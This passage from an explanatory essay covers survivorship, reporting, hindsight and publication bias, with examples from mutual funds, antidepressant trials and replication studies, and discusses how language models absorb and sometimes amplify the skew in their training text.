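| Length of record | Survivors only, per year | All funds, per year | Overstatement, in points |
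|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.31% | 0.24% | 0.07 |
| 10 years | 0.78% | 0.12% | 0.66 |
| 20 years | 1.02% | 0.08% | 0.94 |
| 34 years | 1.30% | 0.24% | 1.06 |

Overestimating an investment's annual return by one percentage point would lead a saver to overestimate its final value after 34 years by roughly 40%.

The bias grows with the length of the record because funds tend to close after several poor years, not just one. Suppose a fund closes whenever its total return over two years falls below a threshold. The latest year's return has counted towards only one such total, but a return from the middle of the record has counted towards two, so a poor one could have led to closure at either of two points. The older returns that remain on file have therefore been selected more strictly. The effect levels off after about 15 years. Lengthening the record makes the estimate worse here, whereas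 enlarging a corpus with more text of the same kind does not change its reporting bias.

Looking only at survivors can also hide a real pattern. Carhart and colleagues found that funds' good or bad returns tended to persist, but less so among surviving funds. One reason is that funds that do badly twice in a row are the most likely to close.

More recent data show that leaving out vanished funds can change a conclusion as well as a number. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, a study by the fund company Dimensional, covers 1,557 surviving and 2,545 vanished US share funds from 1991 to 2020. It measures each fund's alpha, the return left after allowing for its exposure to known sources of market return. The median alpha was −0.84% a year among survivors and −1.44% among all funds. Among survivors, 4.5% had a reliably positive alpha, compared with an estimated 3.2% from luck alone, so the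 survivors appear to include some skilled managers. Among all funds, 2.4% had a reliably positive alpha, which is less than luck alone would produce.

For most purposes the right figure includes closed funds, but it can also mislead. A paper by the Investment Adviser Association (2021), a trade group, cites the researcher Juhani Linnainmaa's argument that adjusting for survivorship can create a "reverse survivorship bias". Some funds close because of bad luck, so their records include the last poor years but not the better years that might have followed. The full record therefore shows what investors earned but understates the skill of the closed funds' managers, which makes it more useful for deciding whether to buy such funds than for judging managers.

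Closure alone is a fairly weak filter. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, 23% of the worst-performing quarter of US share funds closed or merged within the next five years, compared with 10% of the best-performing quarter. A fund in the best quarter was therefore about 1.2 times as likely as one in the worst to remain in the record. By comparison, the Eugene newspaper favored homicide over disease by about 230 to one. Business writing is affected both by closure and by what journalists and authors choose to cover, and no fund database measures those choices.

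### Failures too ordinary to report

The newspapers in the previous section overreported deaths from homicide and terrorism, but failure can go unreported because most failures are dull. *The Failure Gap*, a 2025 paper in a psychology journal, finds that people underestimate failure in more than 30 areas of life. For example, five times as many weapons get past airport security as people think.

A post on the finance blog The Big Picture, also titled *The Failure Gap* (2026), reports that failure occurred about 61% of the time, while people estimated 41% on average. At the 20 largest US colleges, for example, about 64% of students do not complete their degrees. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, news coverage, social media and online reviews all underrepresented failures relative to how often they occur. Participants even underestimated failure in competitive sport, where every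 win requires someone to lose. This is consistent with the web counts, in which "won the race" is far more common than "lost the race".

If selective reporting caused the whole error, and people took the accounts they saw at face value, a gap between 61% and 41% would mean that successes were about 2.3 times as likely to be reported as failures. This figure is rough because the averages combine very different subjects, and people may underestimate failure for other reasons, such as wishful thinking.

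Popular books about success select more heavily, because their writers choose both the cases and the features to emphasise, as Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*. In one of their illustrations, only 6 of 17 successes share a feature, and across the whole population that feature is more common among failures. A writer who picks five successes, four of which have the feature, can still make it look like the key to success.

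Lifchits and colleagues then tested whether such examples change what people do. Participants had to predict whether a college graduate or a college dropout was more likely to found a start-up worth over a billion dollars, and they could earn a $1 bonus on top of a 50-cent base payment. One group saw five successful companies with founders who had graduated, another saw five with founders who had dropped out, and a third saw no examples. The two lists contained the same companies and differed only in which founder was named. Spotify, for instance, had one founder of each kind. The researchers told participants that many successful companies had founders of the other kind, and participants had to acknowledge this before betting.

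People who saw the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout than people who saw the graduates. Most reported medium or high confidence, and many wrote explanations of why dropouts or graduates do better. The warning helped as little as Lichtenstein and colleagues' warning about dramatic causes of death. Few participants could have known enough start-up founders to check the examples against their own experience, whereas Pachur's participants could do this with deaths.

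*Moonshots, Investment Booms, and Selection Bias in the Transmission of Cultural Traits* (Hirshleifer and Plotkin, 2021) models firms that decide whether to take up a risky project after seeing how earlier adopters fared, when failures are less visible than successes. Firms that do not allow for this become too optimistic, which leads to a boom in adoption that may collapse or last forever. During a boom, more firms try the project, so there are more successes to write about.

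### Knowing the ending changes the account

People describe failure differently from success even when both are fully documented. Denrell told Krakovsky that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly, although luck may have determined the outcome. Hindsight framing is the habit of choosing details that seem to lead to an outcome the writer already knows.

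*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for finding passages in news that could bias readers, defines hindsight bias as presenting an outcome as having been obvious beforehand. Typical signs are phrases such as "it was inevitable" and citing early warnings without mentioning how uncertain people were at the time. An article can still conclude that a policy's critics were right if it also reports that analysts disagreed when the policy began.

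Baruch Fischhoff published the best-known experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In the first, participants read descriptions of events whose outcomes they were unlikely to know. One of these events, described in the GreaterWrong article *Hindsight bias*, was a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. The four possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. Four groups of students were each told that a different outcome had happened, and a fifth group was not told the outcome. All five groups then gave the probability they would have assigned to each outcome beforehand.

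People judged an outcome more likely after being told it had occurred, whether the outcome was likely or unlikely and whether or not the report was true. A real ending is evidence of what was probable, so some change of mind after learning it is reasonable. But here the groups were told contradictory endings, at most one of which was correct, and each group still judged its own ending more probable than it otherwise would have.

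Participants also changed their minds about which details in the description were relevant. In Fischhoff's other two experiments, people were largely unaware of the effect. They overestimated what they would have known without being told the ending, and what other people had known. Fischhoff called the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been more or less inevitable "creeping determinism", according to *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005), a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

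The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in FORRT's register of replications lists one successful replication of the study and two failures. The successful one, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people. One of the failures, from 2025, concluded that the original experiment had low replicability. The evidence that an ending changes the probabilities readers assign is therefore weaker than the study's fame suggests.

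The distortion in text arises even when writers only choose details for their relevance to the ending, as any competent writer does. An accident report that gave equal space to everything that happened that week would be very hard to use.

### A warning sign that seems to predict failure

In his essay *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff credits Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor as a strong influence. Wohlstetter described how people blamed the American naval commander for overlooking signals that had been buried in noise before the attack. Histories of the attack mention those signals, but few people are interested in similar signals from days when nothing happened.

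Suppose 5% of projects fail, and a warning sign, such as the departure of a senior engineer, occurs in 80% of failures and 25% of successes. Out of 10,000 projects, 500 fail, and 400 of those had the sign. Of the 9,500 that succeed, 2,375 had it. A project with the sign therefore has about a 14% chance of failing (400 out of 2,775).

Suppose somebody writes an account of every project, so there is no survivorship bias. Authors who describe a failure always mention the sign if it was there, but those who describe a success rarely think of it and mention it in only 1% of their accounts.

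| | Failures | Successes | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects where the sign occurred | 400 | 2,375 | 14% |
| Accounts that mention the sign | 400 | 95 | 81% |

The sign is informative, since it raises the risk of failure from 5% to 14%. But someone who relied on the accounts would probably cancel a project that had an 86% chance of success.

Nothing else in the accounts would reveal the mistake. Failures still make up 5% of them, the correct base rate. Among accounts that don't mention the sign, 1.1% describe failures, close to the true 1.4% for projects without it. Almost all of the error is in the estimate for projects with the sign.

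Survivorship bias would reduce this error. If people wrote up successes five times as readily as failures, the accounts would imply a 46% chance of failure after the sign. People would have to write up successes 25 times as readily to bring the figure back to 14%, and failure would then look far too rare overall. The error would grow in a field where people write up failures carefully and ignore successes. If they wrote up failures five times as readily as successes, the implied chance would be 95%.

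A language model that learned from these accounts would reasonably predict trouble when a story mentions an engineer's departure, because authors usually include such a detail to help explain the outcome. On similar text, the prediction would be right about 81% of the time. But a manager who mentions the departure while asking for a forecast has only noticed it and doesn't know the outcome, so the same words are much weaker evidence of failure. How much real models overestimate failure in such cases has to be measured, since they also learn from plans, logs and diaries that people wrote before the outcome.

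### Tests of language models on business questions

There is little direct evidence on whether models inherit these errors. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that models take on the optimism of published science, but only proposes a test. In that test, several models would estimate the chance of success of each of 200 to 500 finished clinical trials, using only what was known when the trial began, and their estimates would be compared with the results.

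The study closest to Denrell's subject is Romasanta, Thomas and Levina's *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (2026). They asked leading models to choose between opposing strategies in seven common business dilemmas. The models mostly preferred standing out from competitors over offering a standard product, using technology to assist workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. They did so whatever company the question described. Detailed descriptions of the company reduced the preference only modestly, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*. The study ran thousands of simulations and the choices were almost uniform, according to the summary by NYU Stern, Levina's business school.

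This fits the idea that models were trained on too many success stories about fashionable strategies, but the study doesn't show that the models overrate these strategies. It has no record of how the strategies turned out, so the popular choice may sometimes have been the better one. Popularity alone can't explain an inflated success rate, as the earlier comparison of methods A and B showed. Later training is another possible cause, since an assistant that learns to give agreeable answers may well favor strategies that help workers over ones that replace them.

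*A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) gave questionnaires to five models, and all of them strongly agreed that social responsibility is compatible with profit. Companies that are both responsible and profitable have an incentive to publicise it, so selective reporting could have produced this belief. But the questionnaire measured agreement with general statements, and the researchers did not compare the answers with company accounts. The answers also changed substantially when the researchers asked the models to play an employee of a particular kind of company.

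Models do well on the related task of picking promising founders. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine models could identify the founders who would succeed. In the benchmark's market index, 1.9% of founders succeeded. Among the founders DeepSeek-V3 picked, at least 11% did, more than six times the index rate. The start-up programme Y Combinator achieved 1.7 times the index rate and leading venture capital firms achieved 2.9 times, and most of the models beat both.

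This is evidence that the models can rank founders. It doesn't show whether they overestimate start-ups' chances in general, because a model could rank founders correctly and still predict that a third of them will succeed.

Evidence about shares is also indirect. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) warns that survivorship bias in a corpus can become a preference in the model, and cites a finding that models favour the shares of large companies when the evidence conflicts. Large companies are survivors, which could explain the preference, but people also write more about them, and some investors prefer them for sensible reasons such as stability. The finding doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

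Tests of models can also suffer from survivorship bias. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) had model-driven agents devise trading strategies and reports a null result. It used a current list of shares, which left out all but eight of the companies that had disappeared from the stock exchange. Surviving shares tend to have risen, so the omission made the strategies look better than they were. This makes the null result more convincing, but a positive result would have needed a correction.

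Testing whether models judge past events as more foreseeable than they were is harder, because a model may remember the outcome. *HindsightBench* (2026) tested whether 15 models used later knowledge when making decisions set at a past date. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) shows how strong such memory can be. A model given no financial information put the probability that Amazon's capital spending had risen in the third quarter of 2020 at about 97%, and it had. These tests detect recall rather than Fischhoff's effect, since a model that remembers an outcome may or may not also judge that people at the time should have foreseen it.

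No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to separate the effect of telling a model the outcome from the effect of the model remembering it. Fischhoff's design would do this. Researchers could describe an obscure or invented conflict, give the model a different ending in each run, and ask what probability a well-informed observer would have assigned to that ending beforehand. The model cannot remember an ending that the researchers made up.

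## Unpublished null results and inflated effects

Scientific failures are better documented than business failures because some funders and regulators register studies before anyone knows the results. Researchers have compared these registers with journals to measure publication bias, the greater chance that a study is published if its result is positive. Most of the unpublished studies have null results, meaning they found no statistically detectable effect.

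A careful reader would trust research papers more than any other text on whether a treatment or policy works, so bias in them is hard to correct from the rest of a corpus. This bias can enter when researchers decide whether to write a paper, when journals decide whether to accept it, and when authors word the abstract.

### Whether anyone writes the paper

*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) traced 221 survey experiments run between 2002 and 2012 by TESS, a US programme that tests researchers' ideas on representative samples of American adults. Researchers compete for places, experts review each proposal, every study must have enough participants, and one survey firm carried out nearly all the experiments. The unpublished studies are therefore unlikely to be just the low-quality ones.

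Franco and colleagues searched for a paper on each experiment and emailed the researchers when they found none. They called a result strong if it supported all or most of the hypotheses, null if it supported few or none, and mixed otherwise. They relied on the researchers' own descriptions of their results, since these determine whether a researcher writes a paper.

| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written up but unpublished | Published |
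|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4.4% | 34.1% | 61.5% |
| Mixed | 82 | 12.2% | 39.0% | 48.8% |
| Null | 48 | 64.6% | 14.6% | 20.8% |

Strong results were about three times as likely to be published as null results. Almost all of that difference arose before submission, because researchers wrote up 96% of their strong results and 35% of their null ones. Among the results they wrote up, 64% of the strong ones and 59% of the null ones were published, a difference that could be due to chance.

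Editors may still have influenced the outcome, because researchers anticipated their decisions. Of 26 researchers who explained by email why they had not written up a null result, 15 believed that nobody would publish it and nine had turned to other projects. The other two had gone on to publish papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples than those in their unpublished studies.

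Null results made up 22% of the experiments but only 9% of the published ones. Franco and colleagues think the bias is probably at least as strong elsewhere in social science, because researchers who have competed for expensive data have more reason than most to publish whatever they find.

### When journals decide before seeing the results

A Registered Report removes the incentive to hide a null result because reviewers assess the question and method, and the journal decides whether to publish, before anyone knows what the study will find. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen standard papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but in only 44% of the Registered Reports.

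The odds of a positive result are 24 to 1 in the standard papers and about 0.8 to 1 in the Registered Reports. If psychologists' hypotheses really succeed as often as they do in the Registered Reports, the standard literature has a reporting ratio of about 30. The ratio of 3 from the TESS experiments would raise the Registered Reports' 44% success rate to only about 70%, so unwritten null results probably explain just part of the gap.

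Researchers who write standard papers can also try several analyses and report the one that worked, or change the hypothesis to fit the data. The two kinds of paper may test different hypotheses, since the new format attracts people who want to check a doubtful claim. Scheel and colleagues think less publication bias, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain part of the gap, but their comparison cannot show how much each cause contributes.

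Other fields also report mostly successes. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a count of over 4,600 papers from many disciplines, in which the share of positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. It also cites a review of 82 articles on solving fluid flow equations with machine learning. Of these, 93% claimed to beat the standard methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak version of the standard method. Such a comparison can produce a positive result even if the researchers report all their results.

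### Antidepressants in journals and in regulators' files

Medicine offers the best check on the literature, because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It has to name the main measure of success in advance and later hand over the raw data. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about the same trials. The bias entered in two steps:

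1. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. Journals published 37 of these, but only 14 of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results. If the articles had reported every result as the FDA saw it, 73% of the published trials would have been positive.
2. Eleven of those 14 articles presented the trial as a success. The drug had not done significantly better than a placebo on the main measure, so the article highlighted some other, favourable result. Nine of the 11 left out the original measure altogether. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials, or 94%, appeared positive.

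The selection formula covers only the first step because it assumes that reports are truthful about the outcome. In the second step, failed trials enter the corpus reported as successes, so counting the missing trials would not be enough to correct the estimate.

The drugs also appeared more effective than they were. Effect size measures how much a treatment changes an outcome, here as the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations (SD). It averaged 0.31 across all trials in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, 32% higher. In the FDA's analysis, the published trials averaged 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. Missing trials therefore account for about 0.06 of the 0.10 gap, and differences between the articles and the FDA's analysis of the same trials account for about 0.04.

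The drugs worked better than a placebo on average, even in the full files. All 12 had won approval, so they are a selected group. More than 90% of the drug candidates that enter clinical trials never win approval, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, and a forecast for a new candidate needs to account for those failures.

de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, added 31 trials of newer drugs and looked at how the abstracts described the results. Of 105 trials, the FDA considered 52 negative or questionable, and journals published 25 of those. By this team's classification, ten of the 25 articles turned the result into a positive one by dropping or demoting the main measure. Another ten admitted that the main result was not significant but worded the abstract favourably, five of them only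 mildly. One article without an abstract discussed a "trend for efficacy".

One article reported no significant difference on its main measure, yet concluded that the trial "demonstrates an antidepressant effect". Such wording is called spin. Only four of the 77 published trials stated clearly that the drug had not beaten the placebo.

Later papers then cited the positive trials more often, an average of 92 times compared with 32 for the negative ones. Each time a paper in a corpus repeats a result, it adds to that result's reporting rate. The trials that still appeared negative made up 19% of the published trials but, if those averages hold throughout, received only about 8% of the citations.

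The literature on psychotherapy for depression has a slant similar to that of drug trials, where companies have an obvious reason to hide failures. In a set of 142 psychotherapy papers, 49 had negative results, but only 12 abstracts concluded that the therapy was no better than the comparison. De Vries and colleagues could not tell which abstracts were misleading, because most of the trials had not registered a main measure to check them against.

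The bias has since weakened in antidepressant research. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. Half of the trials were positive. Journals accurately reported all of the positive trials and 47% of the negative ones, compared with 11% of the negative trials of older drugs. The effect size was 0.29 in journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, a difference of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. The difference fell to about zero when the analysis included only doses the FDA had clearly approved, although approval favours doses that did well in trials.

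New rules are a likely cause of the improvement. Many medical journals began to require advance registration in 2005, and a US law of 2007 made it compulsory for most drug trials. In de Vries and colleagues' data, journals published all 25 trials that finished in 2004 or later, including nine negative ones. Thirty trials of four drugs is still a small sample, however, and models can still learn from the older papers, which cover familiar drugs such as Prozac and Zoloft.

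### Why published effects are too large

Selection exaggerates the size of an effect even when every published paper is right that the effect exists. Suppose a training course improves people's test scores by 0.2 SD, and many teams each test it on 50 people who take the course and 50 who don't. Chance makes the teams' estimates vary around 0.2, with a standard error of

√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2 SD

By convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means above 0.39 SD. That is almost twice the true effect, so a team that measured the effect exactly right would have a null result. Only about 17% of the teams would find a significant improvement. If they are the only ones to publish, the average published effect can be calculated with the formula for surviving firms, using the true effect as the average, the standard error as the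 spread and 0.392 as the cut-off:

0.2 + 0.2 × φ(0.96) ÷ (1 − Φ(0.96)) ≈ 0.50

The literature would then report an effect two and a half times too large. The same calculation for other true effects, again with 50 people in each group, shows how little the published average reveals:

| True effect | Teams with a significant improvement | Average published effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.47 SD |
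| 0.2 SD | 17% | 0.50 SD |
| 0.5 SD | 71% | 0.60 SD |

A useless course and a modestly useful one would look almost identical in published papers. If 1,000 teams studied each course, they would produce about 25 papers on the useless one and 170 on the useful one, but a reader could use those counts to tell the courses apart only if they knew how many teams had studied each.

Larger studies reduce the exaggeration. When the true effect is 0.2, the published average falls to about 0.28 with 200 people per group. With 800, almost every team finds a significant improvement, so the published average is correct to two decimal places. Small studies therefore tend to report larger effects than big ones, and some statistical corrections use this pattern.

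Real literatures contain some null results, so the factor of two and a half is an extreme case. If the teams published significant improvements at the TESS rate for strong results (61.5%) and everything else at the rate for null ones (20.8%), the average published effect would be about 0.27, or roughly a third too large. That is close to the excess in the older antidepressant trials, but the match is partly luck because those trials varied in size and in true effect.

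Repeating published studies gives another measure of the inflation. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports new tests of 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The replicators chose only positive claims, which guarantees some shrinkage for the reason shown in the example. Differences in participants, period and method may also have reduced the effects, so publication bias may not explain the whole drop.

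### The null result gap

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to express the distortion as a single number and to work out what it does to "AI scientists", systems that read the literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments and write papers. The "null result gap" is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true:

gap = P(presented as successful | published) − P(true | published)

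For psychology, Chauhan subtracts 36% from 92% and gets a gap of 56 percentage points. The paper gives no source for the 92%, but the figure is plausible, since it lies between the 88.6% peak across disciplines and the 96% for standard psychology papers. The 36% is the weaker figure because it is the share of 100 psychology studies that a large project replicated, and Chauhan's definition equates "true" with "successfully replicating".

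The invented training course shows why they differ. All the published papers correctly report that the course works, so the gap should be zero. Suppose a team tries to replicate one of them, using 170 people per group and planning for the published effect of 0.50. The team would have a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect that large, which matches the median for the replications in the 2026 project. But the true effect is 0.2, which the team would have only about a 45% chance of detecting. Fewer than half of such replications would succeed, and Chauhan's method would give a gap of about 55 points even though none of the hypotheses is false.

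Psychology surely contains false hypotheses, but the replication rate can't show how many, and it also depends on what counts as success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* applies 13 criteria, under which the share of papers that replicated ranges from 28.6% to 74.8%. In a sample of 200 papers from the same project, 89.6% of the claims were statistically significant, which is 15 to 61 percentage points above those replication rates.

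Chauhan then argues that an AI scientist would widen the gap in three stages. Its search would favour papers that support the hypothesis, its summary would smooth over mixed evidence, and an automated reviewer would prefer confident, novel claims. Chauhan assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a combined factor of 2.18. The paper describes them as "first-order estimates, not direct measurements", and the evidence behind them is only loosely related. The search multiplier, for instance, draws partly on the TESS finding, but that finding concerns which studies get published, which the gap already reflects. The reviewer multiplier draws on models' tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first, which is unrelated to whether a result is positive.

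The gap also can't grow by this factor. If 36% of published hypotheses are true, a system that presented them all as successful would have a gap of 64 points, only 1.14 times the original 56. Chauhan describes the factor as an index, not a probability, but defines it both as the product of the multipliers and as that product times the gap, which gives 1.22. The multipliers would make more sense as reporting ratios, which would raise the odds of a positive account from 11.5 to about 25, and the positive share from 92% to 96%.

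The mechanism is still plausible. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. A large replication across many laboratories found little support for it. A system that retrieved only the earlier papers would find consistent positive evidence, and could propose new treatments based on it without inventing anything.

### How models read studies

Researchers have measured one of these stages, in which a model reads a study and reports the findings. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on 30 abstracts of cancer trials. In every trial the treatment had failed on the main measure, but the abstract made it sound beneficial. The study paired each abstract with a version that researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. Both versions replaced the treatment's name with a neutral label so that a model could not rely on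 prior information about the drug.

The models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. On average they scored the spun version 3.38 points higher than the neutral one. Cancer researchers and clinicians who had read the same pairs in an earlier study scored the two versions only 0.71 points apart. Every model was swayed more than the experts, including models that were good at spotting spin when asked to look for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best at this, was correct 97% of the time.

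The spin also carried over into simplified summaries that the models wrote for lay readers. Three models rated the treatments from those summaries alone, and again gave higher scores when the original abstract had been spun. Yun and colleagues could not tell whether the summaries increased the spin or only repeated it.

The models' reaction was partly reasonable, because the two versions sometimes contained different facts. In one pair, about screening for cervical disease, the spun abstract led with a subgroup in which the new method detected significantly more cases. The neutral abstract gave the result for all the women, where the difference was not significant. GPT-4o Mini scored the spun abstract 7 and the neutral one 3. A reader with only the spun abstract would have had some reason for optimism, though an expert would probably have wondered why it featured a subgroup.

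Asking the models to check for spin before judging the treatment reduced the average difference from 3.38 to 1.14. This helped less on 150 abstracts from other medical fields, for which GPT-4o had written the neutral versions. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect may differ in size for current models.

Models can also lose the limits of a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broader than the original if it did any of the following and the original did not:

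- It dropped a quantity and described a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It moved a result from the past tense to the present.
- It turned a finding into a recommendation.

ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek broadened the conclusions of the texts they summarized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. For medical articles, the odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts who write a medical journal's digest. Asking for accuracy often made the problem worse. When DeepSeek was simply asked to summarize medical abstracts, broad conclusions appeared in 26 more summaries per 100 than in the originals. When the prompt warned it to avoid inaccuracies, the difference rose to 67. Claude models stayed closest to the originals, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved when the prompt asked for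 accuracy.

The definition is strict, since it counts "the drug reduces pain" as broader than "the drug reduced pain", though many readers would take the two to mean the same. Under it, "the drug does not work" overgeneralises one failed trial just as "the drug works" overgeneralises one successful trial, so the study doesn't show that models make the literature more positive.

It does show that they discard information that forecasts need. Across the tested models and prompts, the most common change was replacing a quantified finding with a general one. If a summary says that patients benefit from a treatment, instead of reporting that 30 of 50 improved, readers can't work out the success rate or how uncertain it is.

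## What language models absorb from skewed text

A model that summarises a trial can work from the abstract, but when someone asks how often a treatment fails and supplies no document, the answer depends on what the model learned from its training text. Training could copy the skew in that text, amplify it or partly correct it. If Method A succeeds 60% of the time but in 88% of written accounts, a model that estimates 88% copies the skew, one that estimates 95% amplifies it, and one that estimates 75% partly corrects it.

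The reporting ratio lets us compare these errors on one scale. Method A's true odds of success are 1.5, and its reporting ratio is 5, meaning people are 5 times as likely to write about a success as about a failure. An estimate of 95% means odds of 19, which would match the written reports if the ratio were nearly 13. An estimate of 75% means odds of 3, which would match them if the ratio were only 2.

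To tell whether a language model copies the skew in text or amplifies it, a researcher needs an outcome's real frequency, its frequency in text and the model's estimate. Few studies have all three. Researchers also measure a model's estimate in two ways, which often give different results.

### Sentence probabilities and stated estimates

A researcher can calculate the probability a model gives a sentence, such as "The installation failed", by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The researcher can also ask the model how often installations fail.

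The probability of a sentence depends on more than the frequency of the event. Roughly,

probability of a sentence ∝ how often the event happens × how often people write about it × how often they choose those words

A high probability for a sentence about a rare disaster may therefore be an accurate prediction of what people write.

Researchers limit the effect of wording on a model's scores by comparing two sentences made of the same words, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Without this control, the effect is large. Kauf and colleagues compared pairs with nearly the same meaning, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer". People's plausibility ratings for the two versions correlated at 0.90, but the models' scores correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56. Wagner and Abend note that a model may also divide an event's probability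 among several wordings, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", so a researcher who checks only one will underestimate it. Matching the words does not correct for differences in how often events are reported, because one of the two events may still be more newsworthy.

When a model states an estimate, it is still predicting text, in this case the number that follows the question. But it can draw on different passages, such as accident tables, surveys and answers to similar questions. A model could therefore give "the plane crashed" more probability than "the plane landed safely" and still answer correctly that almost every flight lands safely. Stated estimates can also be wrong, because the model may repeat a popular misconception or misread the question, or because post-training may have made its answers too optimistic.

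Which measure works better depends on the task. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) tested Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each before and after post-training. All had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On pairs like the nanny and the boy, sentence probabilities were higher for the plausible version 71% to 82% of the time. Direct questions gave erratic results. The post-trained Mistral chose correctly 84% of the time when asked which of two sentences was more plausible, but it scored 50%, no better than guessing, when another prompt asked for a yes or no about one sentence. Falcon and MPT did no better than guessing with any of the prompts. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) also favoured sentence probabilities, in tests of grammar and meaning.

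Those tests only measure whether a model can tell which of two sentences is more plausible, but assessing a risk requires estimating its actual level. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) used US census data to test predictions about outcomes that the available information leaves uncertain. The probabilities that models gave to multiple-choice answers separated likely cases from unlikely ones well, but did not match actual frequencies well. Base models were too uncertain and post-trained models too confident. The post-trained models were substantially better calibrated when asked to state the risk in a chat.

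### Rare events in early models

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, collected all three figures needed to test for amplification. They repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparison of how often people do things and how often they write about them, and added three models from 2018 and 2019 (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2). They took the real frequency of each action over a lifetime from published US statistics, and its frequency in text from Google's phrase counts. For the models, they used templates such as "The person is ..." and recorded the score of each verb that could fill the gap.

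They then measured how far each set of shares was from reality using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. Its usual form is

KL divergence = sum over all actions of (real share) × ln(real share ÷ estimated share)

The phrase counts had a divergence from reality of 2.94, lower than RoBERTa (3.08) or BERT and GPT-2 (both 3.77). The models came closer than the counts for some frequent actions, such as blinking and eating, but did worse for others, such as thinking and breathing. They also gave some rare events, such as dying, a larger share than they had in the text.

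If Shwartz and Choi used this form, each action counts in proportion to its real share, so the totals depend mostly on constant activities like breathing. The evidence that the models exaggerate rare events therefore comes from the scores of individual actions, not from the totals alone. BERT gave "died" 11.4% of its probability after "The person", possibly because it learned from Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. RoBERTa, which learned from web pages, overestimated newsworthy events such as being murdered or arrested. The template probably contributed to this, since writers who call somebody "the person" are often describing a crime or an accident.

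Shwartz and Choi also had models continue short stories. After "The man turned on the faucet. As a result," a model called GPT wrote that "the water started running in a steady stream", while a small GPT-2 wrote "the fire broke out". After a man received a parking ticket, two versions of GPT-2 had him arrested. These examples don't show how often strange endings occurred. In a larger test, the models had to choose the more likely of two causes or effects, such as whether a girl who finds a bug in her cereal loses her appetite or pours in milk. The best model was right 61% of the time, compared with 55% for a baseline that always picked the same option.

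Shwartz and Choi concluded in 2020 that the models they tested partly overcame reporting bias by giving some probability to trivial facts that the text never states, but amplified the bias for rare and newsworthy events. Their figures describe early models, and some later ones are hundreds of times larger.

Always choosing the most probable ending is one cause of amplification, and it affects models of any size. Suppose a model has copied method A's record exactly and gives success a probability of 88%. If a developer sets it to write the most probable ending each time, all of its stories about method A will end in success.

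### Unlikely events and impossible ones

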